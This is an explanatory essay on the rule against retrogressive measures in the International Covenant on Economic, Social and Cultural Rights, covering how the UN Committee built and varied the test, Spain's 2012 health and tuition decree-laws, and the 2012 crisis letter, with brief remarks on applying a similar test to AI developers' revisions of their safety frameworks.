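# Justified retrogression tests in economic and social rights law, and their possible use for AI safety commitments

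## Rights that are realised over time, and the rule against going backwards

A justified retrogression test is a legal rule that a government may not cut back its protection of a right unless its justification meets certain conditions. The test comes from the law of economic and social rights, the branch of human rights law that deals with housing, health, education, work and social security. A retrogressive measure is a law, policy or budget decision that reduces the existing protection or enjoyment of one of these rights.

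AI companies, like governments, make commitments and sometimes weaken them later. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for and respond to severe risks from their most capable models, and they revise these policies from time to time. The justified retrogression test does not apply to those revisions because human rights treaties bind states. Whether a similar test could apply depends a good deal on how the original works in economic and social rights law.

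This area of law began with the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), or the Covenant. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 16 December 1966, and it entered into force on 3 January 1976. By 30 April 2026 it had 173 parties, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026).

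### Article 2(1), phrase by phrase

Under the general duty in Article 2(1), each state undertakes "to take steps", by itself and through international cooperation, "to the maximum of its available resources", with a view to "achieving progressively" the full realisation of the rights. It must use all appropriate means, legislation in particular. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Committee), the group of experts that monitors the treaty, explained these words in *General comment No. 3* (1990), the starting point for most later argument.

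The duty "to take steps" applies at once. The Committee noted that states undertake "to act" in the French text and "to adopt measures" in the Spanish. It concluded that a state must start within a reasonably short time after the Covenant enters into force for it, and that the steps should be "deliberate, concrete and targeted". A lack of money does not limit this duty, and the Committee also counted the guarantee against discrimination among the immediate obligations. States may choose their means, and the Committee reads the Covenant as neutral between socialist, capitalist and mixed economies, provided that the system is democratic and respects human rights. But the Committee reserved the final decision on whether a state has taken all appropriate measures.

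The phrase about resources lets a poor state plead that it has less to spend. But the Committee counts help available from other countries as part of a state's resources, and it does not accept that a shortage removes the duty. Even in a deep recession, a state must monitor how far people enjoy the rights, draw up plans for improvement, and protect the most vulnerable. The Committee had relatively cheap, targeted programmes in mind for that protection.

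Lawyers call the duty behind the phrase "achieving progressively" progressive realisation. The Covenant's sister treaty on civil and political rights, by contrast, requires states to respect and ensure all its rights immediately. Nobody expects a country to house everyone decently within a year of signing, so the Committee called the phrase a "necessary flexibility device". But it also said that states must move towards the goal "as expeditiously and effectively as possible".

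Even so, it is hard to show that a state has breached a duty with no deadline. Suppose a government sells off a tenth of its public housing and, when challenged, replies that it still means to house everyone in the end. The word "progressively" sets no deadline, and Article 2(1) doesn't specify how many homes would be enough. A rule against going backwards avoids this problem by requiring the state to justify any drop below the level of protection it has already reached. Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, a study of how the Committee has used the rule, sees promise in it because it ties states to what they have already achieved and has a steadying effect in a crisis, when the pressure to cut is greatest.

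The rule against going backwards can demand more explanation from a state that has done more. A state that built 100,000 subsidised homes and let the number fall to 95,000 has to explain the loss. Under this rule, a neighbour of the same size that built 20,000 and kept them all has nothing to explain, although its people are worse housed. The neighbour may well be in breach of the ordinary duty to move forward, but that duty was already hard to enforce.

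### Who interprets the Covenant, and who enforces it

The Committee has eighteen independent members and was created separately from the treaty. As ESCR-Net's *Background Information on the ICESCR* explains, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 member states, set it up in 1985 and elects its members by secret ballot for four-year terms from candidates nominated by the parties to the Covenant.

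The Committee's published interpretations are called general comments. The introduction to *General Comments Adopted by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* records that the Committee decided in 1988, at ECOSOC's invitation, to write them to help states fulfil their reporting obligations. Their role has since grown well beyond that. When the advocacy organisation CESR welcomed the twenty-seventh in September 2025, it described general comments as official guidance on states' obligations and an essential tool for holding governments to account.

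This influence does not make a general comment binding, because states ratified only the treaty and a general comment creates no new obligation by itself. The distinction matters more than usual for retrogression, because the word does not appear in Article 2(1) and the Committee inferred the rule from the duty to make progress. A government can therefore dispute the rule without disputing a clause it signed. The inference may still be sound, since the housing example suggests that the duty would require very little without something like it.

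The Committee supervises states in two ways. The first is reporting, which applies to every party. A state submits a periodic report, the Committee sends it a list of questions, and a delegation answers in Geneva. The Committee then publishes its findings and recommendations, called concluding observations. It also receives information from civil society organisations.

The review process is slow. According to Warwick, the Committee has six hours to question a state about at least five years of policy. Examinations were supposed to be five years apart, but Warwick found that for the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, the gap between the last two averaged 9.7 years. Ireland began its austerity measures in 2008. The Committee examined the country seven years later, in 2015, and recommended phasing the measures out.

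The delays have since got worse. The Committee had 40 reports waiting in February 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Opens Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026), and it reviewed four countries at that session. UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026) records another 49 periodic reports as overdue, over 16 of them by more than ten years. A cash shortage at the UN has cut the meeting time of all its human rights committees, and together they carried out roughly 30 per cent fewer state reviews in 2025, according to ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a report on a joint appeal by 185 civil society organisations.

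The other route is an individual complaint, which can be brought only against a state that has accepted a further treaty, the Optional Protocol. The General Assembly adopted the Protocol in 2008, and it entered into force in 2013. Twenty-nine states, including Spain and Portugal, had accepted it by late September 2024, according to the Committee's *Report on the seventy-fifth and seventy-sixth sessions* (2025). In these cases the Committee looks at what happened to a particular person or family. The Protocol requires it to consider whether the state's steps were reasonable, and to bear in mind that a state may choose among a range of policies.

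The Committee decides few complaints on their merits. At its February 2026 session it disposed of 42, all about housing. According to UN Geneva, it discontinued 39, declared one inadmissible and decided two on the merits, both against Spain. In 2024 it decided three on the merits and discontinued 48, as ECOSOC's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* reported. Only one of the first five rulings that Warwick examined mentioned retrogression, but in that ruling the Committee applied the rule more rigorously than it ever had when reviewing a state's report.

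### One sentence from 1990

The rule against going backwards grew out of the last sentence of paragraph 9 of General Comment No. 3, which the Committee adopted on 14 December 1990. In that paragraph, the Committee told states to move towards full realisation as quickly and effectively as they could. It added that a state should take "deliberately retrogressive measures in that regard" only after "the most careful consideration". Such measures would have to be "fully justified" in the light of all the rights that the treaty protects, and the state would also have to be using all the resources available to it.

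The rule requires a state to consider a cut carefully before making it. The state must justify the cut by reference to the whole set of Covenant rights, so a government that trims housing support to keep hospitals open has at least the right kind of argument. It must also be using the resources it has, so that argument fails if the government has money unspent. The word "deliberately" narrows the rule further, though the Committee did not explain whether a state must intend the cut or the harm.

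Still, probably no one in 1990 thought they were founding a doctrine. "In that regard" refers back to the pace of progress, and Warwick observes that the passage can be read as little more than "a set of stern words" to states that were slow to make progress. The whole sentence is 47 words long, whereas the Committee used 255 words for the idea it introduced in the next paragraph.

The Committee did not return to the subject until nine years later, in a 1999 general comment on the right to education. Nearly every general comment since has included some form of the rule. Warwick counted nine versions of the wording by 2019, and the later ones had longer lists of conditions and placed a heavier burden of proof on the state.

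### The floor under every right

The minimum core is the minimum essential level of each right, which every state has to secure. The Committee based this idea on more than a decade of state reports that it and an earlier body had examined. If any significant number of people in a country go without essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic forms of education, the state is on the face of it failing in its obligations. The Committee argued that without this minimum, the Covenant would largely lose its reason for existing.

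In 1990 the Committee allowed a state to blame a lack of resources for failing to meet its minimum obligations, provided it demonstrated that it had made every effort to use everything at its disposal to meet them first. The Committee has since become stricter about reversals. In several later general comments it declared that a retrogressive measure incompatible with the core obligations simply "constitutes a violation". Warwick likens this to strict liability, where no excuse removes legal responsibility.

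The two positions are hard to reconcile. A state that never reached the core may plead a lack of money, but a state that reached it and then fell back apparently may not, even if the same shortage explains both failures. Warwick also sees significant difficulty, in many cases, in telling where the core of a given right ends. The line between cuts that a state may try to defend and cuts that it may not is therefore less clear in practice than in theory.

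### Ban, presumption or reasons

The rule against going backwards could be any of three quite different things, including a prohibition on backward steps, which is how people often describe it. The three differ in how they treat, for example, a town council that wants to close its library on Sundays after years of opening it.

Under an absolute ban on reducing the hours, the library must stay open on Sundays, whatever the council's motives or finances. If the council only has a duty to give reasons, it can close the library on Sundays once it has published an explanation, and the closure stands even if the explanation is weak. A rebuttable presumption lies between these. The closure is presumed wrong, but the council may try to justify it, for example by showing that hardly anyone comes on Sundays and that shorter weekday hours would have hurt more people. Someone other than the council then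 decides whether the justification is good enough, and if it isn't, the library must open on Sundays.

The presumption therefore differs from the duty to give reasons in that a bad justification has consequences. Both produce a document containing reasons, and they can look much the same until somebody tests those reasons.

The Committee's own wording has varied across this range. Warwick found that it has called retrogression "prohibited", subject to a "strong presumption" against it, something that "should in principle" not happen, and in places "inevitable". No version rules out every reduction, so the presumption best describes the rule for most cuts. Cuts below the minimum core face something much closer to a ban.

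The weakest of the three also appears in General Comment No. 3, where the Committee called it "desirable" that states explain why they consider their chosen measures appropriate, and asked them for specific information whenever they weaken constitutional provisions on these rights. It attached no penalty to a poor explanation. The comment's later sentence on retrogression is more demanding, since a measure that must be "fully justified" can presumably fail that test. But the Committee did not say in 1990 who had to prove the justification, or what would happen if nobody did.

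## What counts as a backward step

*Two steps forward, no steps back* (Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of backward step. Normative retrogression is a weakening of the legal guarantees that protect a right. Empirical retrogression is a decline in how far people actually enjoy the right, which can happen even when the law stays the same.

Warwick illustrates both with social housing. If a parliament repeals a law that guarantees it, anyone who reads the old law and the repeal can see the normative retrogression. Empirical retrogression occurs if the law stays the same but more families come to need homes, until there are too few homes for them. This can happen without anyone in government making a decision.

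### Comparing the old rules with the new

Courtis (2009), in *Standards to Make ESC Rights Justiciable*, had already described how to identify normative retrogression. A court compares the earlier legislation, regulations or practices with the new ones. Any measure that "suppresses, restricts or limits" what legislation already guaranteed is a prima facie violation, meaning a breach unless the state can justify it. Lawyers make similar comparisons in other fields, such as labour law, where they compare a statute with a collective agreement to see which clause is better for the worker.

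Argentina's Supreme Court compared old and new law in this way in the Aquino case, which Courtis describes. Injured employees could previously choose between a fixed payment, without having to prove fault, and a claim for full compensation, for which they had to prove negligence. In 1995 Congress abolished the claim for full compensation, and the court held the new law unconstitutional. Comparing the two laws was enough to show the loss, without statistics on how injured workers fared afterwards.

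This makes the method quick. A parliamentary committee could apply it to a draft bill, before anyone has lost anything. It can also detect what Warwick calls expressive harm, such as the mainly symbolic loss when a state repeals a guarantee that hardly anyone used.

Comparing the old and new texts of a law can show retrogression even if nobody ever enforced the law, and it can miss a housing shortage that leaves families homeless. It also requires both texts, so it would miss an undisclosed change to an AI developer's safety framework.

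Warwick doubts that legislation deserves special treatment, since a government can do as much damage through a budget or an administrative policy. He therefore distinguishes retrogressive measures, which are the state's laws, policies and budgets, from retrogressive effects, which are the results for which there is evidence. The main change from the earlier scheme is that a budget cut can now count as a backward step before there is evidence of its effects. Warwick thinks it would be "perverse" to wait for the damage if the cut is drastic and nothing in the context justifies it.

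He does not treat every cut this way. A school budget may fall because there are fewer children. Even repealing a law may take nothing away if a new statute or court decisions give the same protection. So the comparison has to cover everything that protects the right at each date, which makes it slower and more open to dispute than comparing two statutes.

The wider category matters most when a government breaks a promise. Suppose a government announces money for a new clinic and withdraws it before allocating any. Warwick agrees with an earlier study by O'Connell and others that this may be a retrogressive measure. Its effects would be almost impossible to prove, because no patient ever used the clinic. The loss is easy to see on paper, but only if the promise counts as part of the protection the state had reached. Counting the promise is a fairly generous reading of a rule about going backwards,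 and it could make governments more reluctant to announce anything.

### Waiting for the effects

To show that a housing shortage has become retrogressive, someone might need several years of figures on the growth in need, its effect on waiting lists, and whether the people waiting found anywhere else to live. They must also show that the government was to blame. The state is usually best placed to collect the figures, but it may prefer not to collect embarrassing data, and civil society organisations then tend to have to do it. The Committee did find a decline in actual enjoyment in *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain*, though Warwick considers that an easy case because the applicant had spent twelve years applying for social housing without success.

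On 20 April 2012, Spain's government issued a decree-law that restricted access to public health services for immigrants without legal status. Four weeks later, in its *Concluding observations of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Spain* (2012), the Committee criticised the decree-law for curtailing these immigrants' rights. The Committee was judging the text of the decree-law, since there had been hardly any time for effects to appear.

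When the Committee next examined Spain, it found in its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of Spain* (2018) that the same decree-law had had a "regressive effect" on the right to health. The quality of services had declined, differences between regions had grown, and Spain had still not comprehensively assessed the impact. Anyone who had waited for proof of effects would have waited six years and still lacked the study that could have settled how large they were.

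People who have suffered losses have a better chance if they complain about the text of a law rather than about what happened to them, because measures are much easier to prove. Warwick worries that the rule could become an exercise in legal argument, in which individual experience counts for little until it is severe or widespread enough to serve as proof. He proposes that the Committee accept forecasts more readily, along with testimony from the people affected. This would speed up the process, but a forecast may turn out to be wrong, or nobody may go back to check it.

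### Spain's tuition fees

Both problems arose over university fees. On the same day as the health reform, the Spanish government issued a second decree-law to cut public spending on education. *Real Decreto-ley 14/2012* (2012) changed how public universities set their prices. Spain's Congress confirmed it on 17 May (*Resolución de 17 de mayo de 2012*, 2012). The next day the Committee adopted its findings on Spain, expressing concern at "regressive measures" that increased tuition fees and so jeopardised access for disadvantaged groups.

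No student had yet paid the higher fees. They were due to start in September, when students might have to pay up to 50 per cent more, according to elEconomista's *University tuition could rise 50%, penalties for repeat classes*. The regional governments still had to set the prices. Castilla y León, for example, did so on 5 July 2012, in *Decreto 25/2012*.

The Covenant's text gives good grounds for calling this a backward step. Article 13 calls for equal access to higher education, in particular through the gradual introduction of free education, and Spain was moving towards higher charges. However, the Committee used the word "regressive", and Warwick finds it impossible to tell whether it also meant "retrogressive", the term used in the legal rule. The advocacy group CESR used "retrogressive" when it reported the finding.

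The evidence of effects came years later and was mixed:

- In Catalonia, where fees rose by 66.6 per cent in 2012–13, García Montalvo (2021) found no evidence that the reform had increased the dropout rate. The region had tied the subsidy to family income, so poorer students faced a smaller increase.
- Beneito, Boscá and Ferri (2016), in *Tuition Fees and Student Effort at University*, presented evidence that the increase may have made students work harder. Students paid more each time they retook a module.
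- The trade union CCOO counted 77,000 fewer students at public universities than in 2011–12, out of about 1.37 million. It blamed higher fees and reduced scholarships, according to Euro Weekly News' *Public universities on shaky ground in Spain* (2015).

These findings concern different things, so they do not contradict each other. A dropout rate covers only people who enrolled, so it cannot show how many poorer school-leavers never applied. The union's figure might include them, but it would also reflect any effect of the recession or of a smaller university-age population. None of the three directly measures access for disadvantaged groups, which was the Committee's concern.

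The Catalan result suggests that the size of a fee increase is a poor guide to its harm when a subsidy changes at the same time. It is weaker evidence about regions that designed their fees differently. The European Students' Union's *Resolution on public prices and consecutive enrolment fees in Spanish universities* put the increase between 2012 and 2019 at 20 per cent nationally and 70 per cent in some regions.

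The Committee never settled the question. In 2018 it criticised the effect of austerity on education in some regions but did not mention tuition fees. According to the official consolidated text, Spain repealed the decree-law with effect from 12 April 2023, almost eleven years after the Committee had asked for a review. A test based only on effects would probably have produced no finding in that time. Testing the measure as written produced a finding within a month, but that finding rested on a prediction that the Committee did not later check.

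### Compared with when?

Whether a step counts as backward depends on the earlier position it is compared with, as Spain's scholarships show. During the 2012 review, Spain said its scholarship budget had grown by 80 per cent since 2004 (UN Geneva, 2012). The union's complaint about reduced scholarships started from 2011–12. Both could be right, because the budget could have grown for seven years and then shrunk.

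Courtis's method implies that a new law should be compared with the one it replaced. This stops a government from excusing a cut by pointing to how bad things were a decade ago. But it works badly for a series of small cuts. If a government cuts a benefit by 2 per cent a year, each cut looks minor compared with the previous year's level, but after ten years the benefit has lost about 18 per cent of its value.

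The alternative is to compare current protection with the highest level the state has ever reached. The Committee came close to this in 2012, when it recommended that Spain's austerity measures uphold "the level of the protection attained". Under this test, the ten small cuts would count as a backward step. So would withdrawing an emergency payment introduced in a recession once people were back in work. The government may have a good justification for withdrawing the payment, but it would have to give one.

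Tests based on effects face a further complication because outcomes change for reasons other than policy. In a recession, more people lose their homes even if the government does nothing different, so comparing this year with last year would attribute the whole increase to the government. Comparing this year with what would have happened under the old policy would isolate the government's contribution. That baseline is better in principle, but nobody can observe it directly, and economists may disagree about the estimate.

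The Committee has not adopted any of these baselines as a general rule. For a measure, the best baseline seems to be the law immediately before it, provided that the reviewer can add together cuts that belong to one policy. For effects, a trend over several years would be safer than a single date, because someone could choose a date that gives the result they want.

### Standing still

Whether a lack of progress also counts as a backward step is unclear. Warwick writes that the rule addresses backward steps "and perhaps stagnation". The answer depends partly on what the rule is for. Warwick (2025), in *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression*, groups the Committee's different versions of the rule into four models. In one, "retrogression" is the name for a state's failure to advance quickly and effectively enough, so a state that stood still could be in breach. In another, the rule is a new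 obligation that has separated from the duty to make progress, so requiring an actual decline would make more sense.

The Asia Pacific Forum's *Defending Dignity*, a manual for national human rights institutions, treats failure to improve separately from retrogressive measures. If the number of households without drinking water stays the same for a decade, the manual says there is a strong case that the state is failing in its duty of progressive realisation. Keeping the two separate seems better. If every failure to improve counted as a backward step, the rule against backward steps would lose the clear starting point that makes it easier to enforce.

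A wage or benefit that stays the same can still be a backward step when prices rise. At 3 per cent inflation, a wage frozen for five years buys about 14 per cent less. Spain froze its minimum wage in 2011. The Committee criticised the freeze in 2012 because the wage did not allow a decent standard of living, and recommended adjusting it regularly to the cost of living. In 2018 it asked Spain to restore the link between social security benefits and living costs. It did not describe either problem as retrogression, though the effect on workers and pensioners is much the same as that of an explicit cut.

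Neglect can have a similar result. A report on water to the UN Human Rights Council discusses infrastructure that deteriorates because of a lack of investment in operation and maintenance. A water company's legal duties may be unchanged, but if its pipes leak, people get less water than before. In both cases, a reviewer who looks only at the law would miss the decline in purchasing power or water supply.

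### Deliberate cuts and deliberate harm

Neglect also raises the question of intention. In General Comment No. 3, the Committee wrote of "deliberately retrogressive measures", and Warwick shows that this phrase has two possible meanings. It can require only that the state adopted the measure deliberately, whether or not it wanted people to lose protection, or it can require that the state intended that loss.

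The grammar favours the second reading, since "deliberately" describes "retrogressive". According to Warwick, most scholars tend to favour it too, as did the Limburg Principles, influential guidelines that a group of experts drew up in the 1980s. *Litigation on the Progressive Realisation of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (Casla, Ponce and colleagues, 2025) describes a presumption against measures that would "deliberately result in steps backwards", which also seems to apply the intention to the result.

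Britain's austerity policies show how much the two readings differ. Warwick recounts that UK governments pursued austerity through legislation, policy and budgets from 2009 onwards. Public services closed, and further losses followed as the effects spread through the economy. Ministers argued that the policy was justified and also disputed the harm. In 2014, for example, the government dismissed a study that linked food bank use to benefit cuts.

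On the first reading, the rule covers any of these measures that reduced people's rights, because the government plainly meant to adopt them. The government would then have to justify them, and might succeed. On the second reading, the rule applies only to governments that want to make people worse off, so it may cover none of these measures and would hardly ever apply. Warwick notes that no public evidence has ever shown an intention to harm people's living standards. Such evidence would be surprising, because ministers who cut benefits generally say, and often believe, that they are protecting the public finances.

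It is also unclear whose intention counts, because a cut may pass through a finance ministry, a cabinet, a parliament and several local authorities, each with its own reasons. Warwick asks whether intention could be proved by a campaign group's warning before the decision or a parliamentary debate about the likely harm, or only by a minister's open admission. The first two would show that the government knew what would happen, but not that it wanted it to happen. A rule based on knowledge would be a workable compromise, but the Committee has not adopted one.

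The first reading has the opposite weakness, because "deliberate" would then exclude very little beyond losses that follow from no measure at all, such as a housing shortage that grows while the law stays the same. The Committee counts laws, strategies, policies and programmes as measures, and international law attributes even the acts of minor officials to the state. Warwick finds it hard to think of a measure that would not be deliberate in this sense.

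Warwick also points out a tension in the rule. A deliberate measure triggers it, but "the most careful consideration" helps to justify the measure. Evidence that a government studied a cut for months and commissioned an independent assessment of its impact therefore proves that the cut was deliberate, but also helps to justify it to the Committee.

On the first reading, this is mostly a minor problem. Nearly every measure is deliberate anyway, so a government loses little by studying its plans, and the study helps when it has to justify them later. The second reading is worse because it discourages governments from studying the effects of their plans. If a government commissions a study and learns that a cut will leave 10,000 people without adequate housing, it has produced evidence against itself. If it avoids finding out, it can say that it never intended the result, and may escape the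 rule altogether.

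## What a justification must show: reasons, necessity, time limits and equal treatment

The conditions a government must meet to justify a backward step differ among the Committee's documents, four of which matter most. General Comment No. 3 (1990) contains the original sentence. General Comment No. 19 (2007), on the right to social security, has a longer list of conditions in paragraph 42. During the financial crisis, the Committee's chairperson, Ariranga Pillay, sent the parties to the Covenant a shorter and different list in the *Letter dated 16 May 2012 addressed by the Chairperson* (2012). The Committee reworked that list in *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), a statement on loans that require spending cuts.

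| Version | What the state must show | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| General Comment No. 3 (1990) | Careful consideration, justification by the totality of Covenant rights, full use of available resources | First version |
| General Comment No. 19, paragraph 42 (2007) | The same, for social security. The Committee also looks at six factors: reasonable justification, alternatives, participation, discrimination, lasting or unreasonable impact, independent review | Strong presumption against cuts, burden of proof on the state |
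| Chairperson's letter (2012) | The policy is temporary, necessary and proportionate, does not discriminate, mitigates inequality and protects the minimum core | Time limit and tax measures added, six factors left out |
| Statement on public debt (2016) | Much the same as in 2012, for measures that are "unavoidable" | Looser time limit, six factors restored for social security |

The wording may not have settled since then. *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025) raised Warwick's count of versions to ten. The 2016 statement still appears to be the Committee's main guidance on cuts made in a crisis. UN Geneva (2025) reported the adoption of General Comment No. 27, but that comment concerns the environmental dimension of sustainable development.

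The 1990 sentence still applies alongside the 2007 list. Warwick breaks that sentence into five questions, beginning with whether the measure is a backward step, and treats the list's six factors as a further stage. In principle, a government could answer all five questions well and still fail at that stage, for example because its cut left some people without a minimum income. In practice, the Committee rarely works through the steps in order, and Warwick thinks the early ones have become mere preliminaries to a general weighing of factors.

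The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) combined the 2007 and 2012 lists into one that was stricter than either. For instance, a state had to show a "compelling State interest" and prove that it had exhausted less restrictive alternatives.

### Reasons and resources

The justification has to refer to the totality of the Covenant rights. The High Commissioner explicitly said that a state cannot justify austerity simply by pointing to fiscal discipline, and has to show why the cuts were necessary to protect the rights as a whole. For example, a finance ministry that closes a half-empty hospital to meet a deficit target has to explain which rights the lower deficit will protect.

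In 2016 the Committee accepted that programmes to reduce a deficit "may be necessary" for economic and social rights, presumably because a state that cannot borrow may soon be unable to pay its teachers. The condition therefore excludes few aims outright, but it requires the government to explain how its aim serves those rights.

A cut that pays for something outside the Covenant, such as fighter aircraft, is harder to justify. The government might invoke Article 4, a separate clause that allows it to limit the rights in order to promote the general welfare, if the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights. Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, reads this clause as a way to resolve conflicts between rights, or between rights and the legitimate interests of the community. He does not think it permits exceptional responses to security threats, so it would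 probably be a poor defence of such a cut.

The state must also be making full use of its resources, but it can be hard to say what those are, as the bank rescues after 2008 showed. According to the High Commissioner, European countries spent €4.5 trillion on rescuing their financial industries between 2008 and 2011, or 37 per cent of the European Union's economic output. Many states then cut spending because their deficits had grown. These cuts look unavoidable if the assessment starts after the rescue, when the money has gone, but an earlier starting point would include the government's choice to spend that money on banks. Some rescues probably did prevent a banking collapse that would have destroyed jobs and pensions, but that doesn't explain why people on benefits should bear the cost rather than shareholders or people with high incomes.

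The 2012 letter requires states to use "all possible measures, including tax measures" to support payments that mitigate inequality. Available resources therefore seem to include money that a government could reasonably raise, as well as money that it already has. A budget that cut disability benefits by €200 million and gave up the same amount in revenue by lowering the top rate of income tax would be very hard to defend.

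Lawyers disagree about how closely an outside body should check a state's claim that it lacks resources. In *Public Budget Analysis for the Realization of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, the legal scholar De Schutter quotes a 1987 article in which Philip Alston and Gerard Quinn argued that a well-supported plea of scarcity deserves deference, especially when the state makes its decisions in a regular and principled way. De Schutter goes further in *The rights-based welfare state* (2018), arguing that the Committee's norms are insufficient for judging budgets and that reviewers should consider together how a state raises money, how it spends it and what results. Looking only at spending would allow a government to create a shortage by failing to collect taxes and then use the shortage as its excuse.

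### Necessity, measured in rights

When courts test whether a measure is proportionate, they usually ask whether it has a legitimate aim and can achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In its 2012 letter, the Committee gave "necessary and proportionate" a different meaning. A cut meets this standard if every other policy, or doing nothing, would be worse for economic, social and cultural rights.

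Taken literally, this is a ranking. If H(p) is the total harm that a policy p does to Covenant rights, a cut c passes only if H(c) < H(p) for every alternative p, including inaction. Imagine a government with a budget gap of €1 billion, and score the harm of each option out of 100:

- doing nothing, which will leave hospitals without money: 60
- cutting housing benefit: 40
- raising the tax on everyday goods: 30
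- raising the tax on high incomes: 10

The cut to housing benefit fails the necessity test because both tax rises would do less harm. It is better than doing nothing, which is the comparison ministers tend to make.

At most one policy can pass this test, which is hard to reconcile with the "margin of appreciation", or room for choice, that the same letter leaves to states. Nobody can produce the scores either, because it is hard to compare one family's lost home with another's delayed operation, and harder still to add up such losses across a country.

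Warwick considers this literal reading but finds a looser one more plausible, under which a measure must be necessary and proportionate in the context of the crisis, with due regard for rights. The Committee shortened the test to "necessary and proportionate" when it examined Iceland in 2012. The context also supports this reading, since the governments that worried the Committee were weighing rights against deficits, and few were choosing between two policies that were both good for rights.

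He also sees a danger in the looser reading because it weighs economic benefits against rights, so a large enough gain in growth could outweigh a right. The economic benefit of a single cut is extremely hard to measure, so the Committee might end up relying on a government's assurance that there was no alternative.

The literal reading has gained some support since Warwick wrote. The Committee's 2016 statement repeated the full definition and applied it to retrogressive measures that are "unavoidable". The comparison probably works best as a way to rule out cuts. A government could hardly prove that its cut was better than every imaginable policy, but its justification should fail if a realistic alternative would clearly have done less harm to rights.

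Cuts made to meet loan conditions are a hard case. Under the 2016 statement, the borrowing state has to ensure that the conditions do not unreasonably reduce its ability to protect rights, and both sides should assess the likely effects before the loan begins. The alternatives to a cut therefore include any better terms that the government could have negotiated. A government may argue that its lenders would otherwise have stopped paying, leaving it unable to fund salaries and hospitals. If losing the loan was the only alternative, the cut may well have been less harmful. The Committee also holds lending states responsible if they coerce a borrower into violating its obligations.

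A cut may also be unnecessary because it does not work. The High Commissioner cited a 2012 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, which found that growth and employment had continued to deteriorate in countries that pursued austerity. If a cut shrinks the economy and does not reduce the deficit, people have lost protection for nothing. The finding is only suggestive evidence that austerity caused the decline, because the countries in the deepest trouble often cut the most, and some might have done even worse otherwise.

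### Temporary cuts and the dispute over the 2012 letter

The time limit is the most disputed condition. General Comment No. 3 has none, and General Comment No. 19 comes closest when it refers to whether a measure will have a "sustained impact". The first requirement in Pillay's letter is that the policy must be "a temporary measure covering only the period of crisis".

A measure can end while its effects continue. If a government freezes pensions for three years while prices rise by 2 per cent a year, and then links pensions to prices again, they will stay almost 6 per cent below their old value unless the government makes up the difference. A child who misses two years of school because of a temporary fee can also suffer a lasting loss. The 2007 question about impact would cover both cases, whereas the 2012 wording, which concerns the policy itself, might miss them.

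A state that raises its pension age because people are living longer has the opposite problem, because there is no crisis to wait out. Read literally, the letter rules out this reform, however good the reasons. The 2016 version is more flexible because measures should "remain in place only insofar as they are necessary", which could be a very long time. In the same statement, the Committee told states leaving a financial assistance programme to review their policies and improve protection as the economy recovers. Portugal's Constitutional Court also had to decide how much it mattered that a cut was temporary, but under Portugal's own constitution.

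Warwick's more basic objection is that the letter introduced emergency reasoning into a treaty that had worked without it. Writers on emergencies distinguish a "business as usual" model, in which the ordinary rules apply throughout a crisis, from an "accommodation" model, which relaxes or suspends some of them until the crisis ends. The Covenant followed the "business as usual" model. Unlike its sister treaty on civil and political rights, it has no derogation clause allowing a state to suspend some of its duties in a public emergency. It already allowed for bad years through progressive realisation, Article 4 and the possibility of justifying a backward step.

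Derogation clauses usually test whether an emergency exists and whether the measure suits it. Warwick finds both tests in the letter, which presupposes a temporary crisis and requires the response to be necessary and proportionate, as derogation rules elsewhere do. The letter also lists a few things that a state may not touch even in a crisis, including the minimum core and non-discrimination. States already had to respect those two limits, so Warwick concludes that the letter replaced a much more demanding set of conditions specific to backward steps with only two, the time limit and necessity.

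Warwick also worries about the lack of safeguards. The letter does not define a crisis or explain who declares one and when it ends. A country may come out of recession within a year but have high unemployment for ten. The letter also does not provide for a special review afterwards. In his later study, Warwick adds that the Committee reviews states too slowly for the time limit to work well. The Committee is likely to treat a measure that ended before the state's examination as temporary, even if it lasted for most of a decade.

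The letter has little formal authority. At the time of Warwick's 2016 article, the Committee had issued only two open letters, and one scholar had suggested that this one might not even count as soft law, meaning guidance that influences states without binding them. But the Committee had examined 54 states since the letter, and in its findings on ten of them it either reminded the state of the letter or repeated its wording.

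A good argument for the letter's flexibility is that a government close to bankruptcy may ignore a test it cannot meet, including the conditions it could have met. Supporters of business as usual reply that refusing special rules is a "strategy of resistance", because governments that have to justify themselves by the normal standard will resort to crisis measures less often. Both arguments are predictions about how governments behave, and there is too little experience under the Covenant to show which is right.

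The letter was also less of a break with the past than Warwick suggests. The Committee had already accepted in General Comment No. 2 (1990), included in the United Nations' *Compilation of General Comments and General Recommendations* (2008), that economic adjustment programmes "will often be unavoidable" and often involve a good deal of austerity. It added that this made protecting the most basic rights more urgent.

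The letter is stricter than the earlier versions in some respects. A permanent cut could pass the 2007 test but not the letter's 2012 test. The letter's clause on discrimination also obliges states to use tax and other measures to mitigate inequality, a condition found in neither General Comment No. 3 nor paragraph 42 of General Comment No. 19, although Warwick treats the clause as a restatement of an existing duty.

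The Committee then restored the six factors in 2016, alongside the conditions from the letter. It now appears to apply both lists to a government that cuts pensions in a crisis. The Committee introduced the factors with the words "as regards the right to social security for instance", so they may also apply to other rights, though it did not say so. It still did not define a crisis. Warwick's criticism of the missing safeguards is therefore now stronger than his claim that the test became looser.

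### Equal treatment

A cut must not discriminate, directly or indirectly. Direct discrimination is fairly easy to recognise, as when a government withdraws a benefit from one ethnic group. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that treats everyone alike does much more harm to one group. For example, a government might save money by requiring 35 years of contributions for a full pension, which would harm women more because they are more likely to have interrupted their careers to care for relatives. In General Comment No. 19, the Committee told states to take account of such differences when they design benefits.

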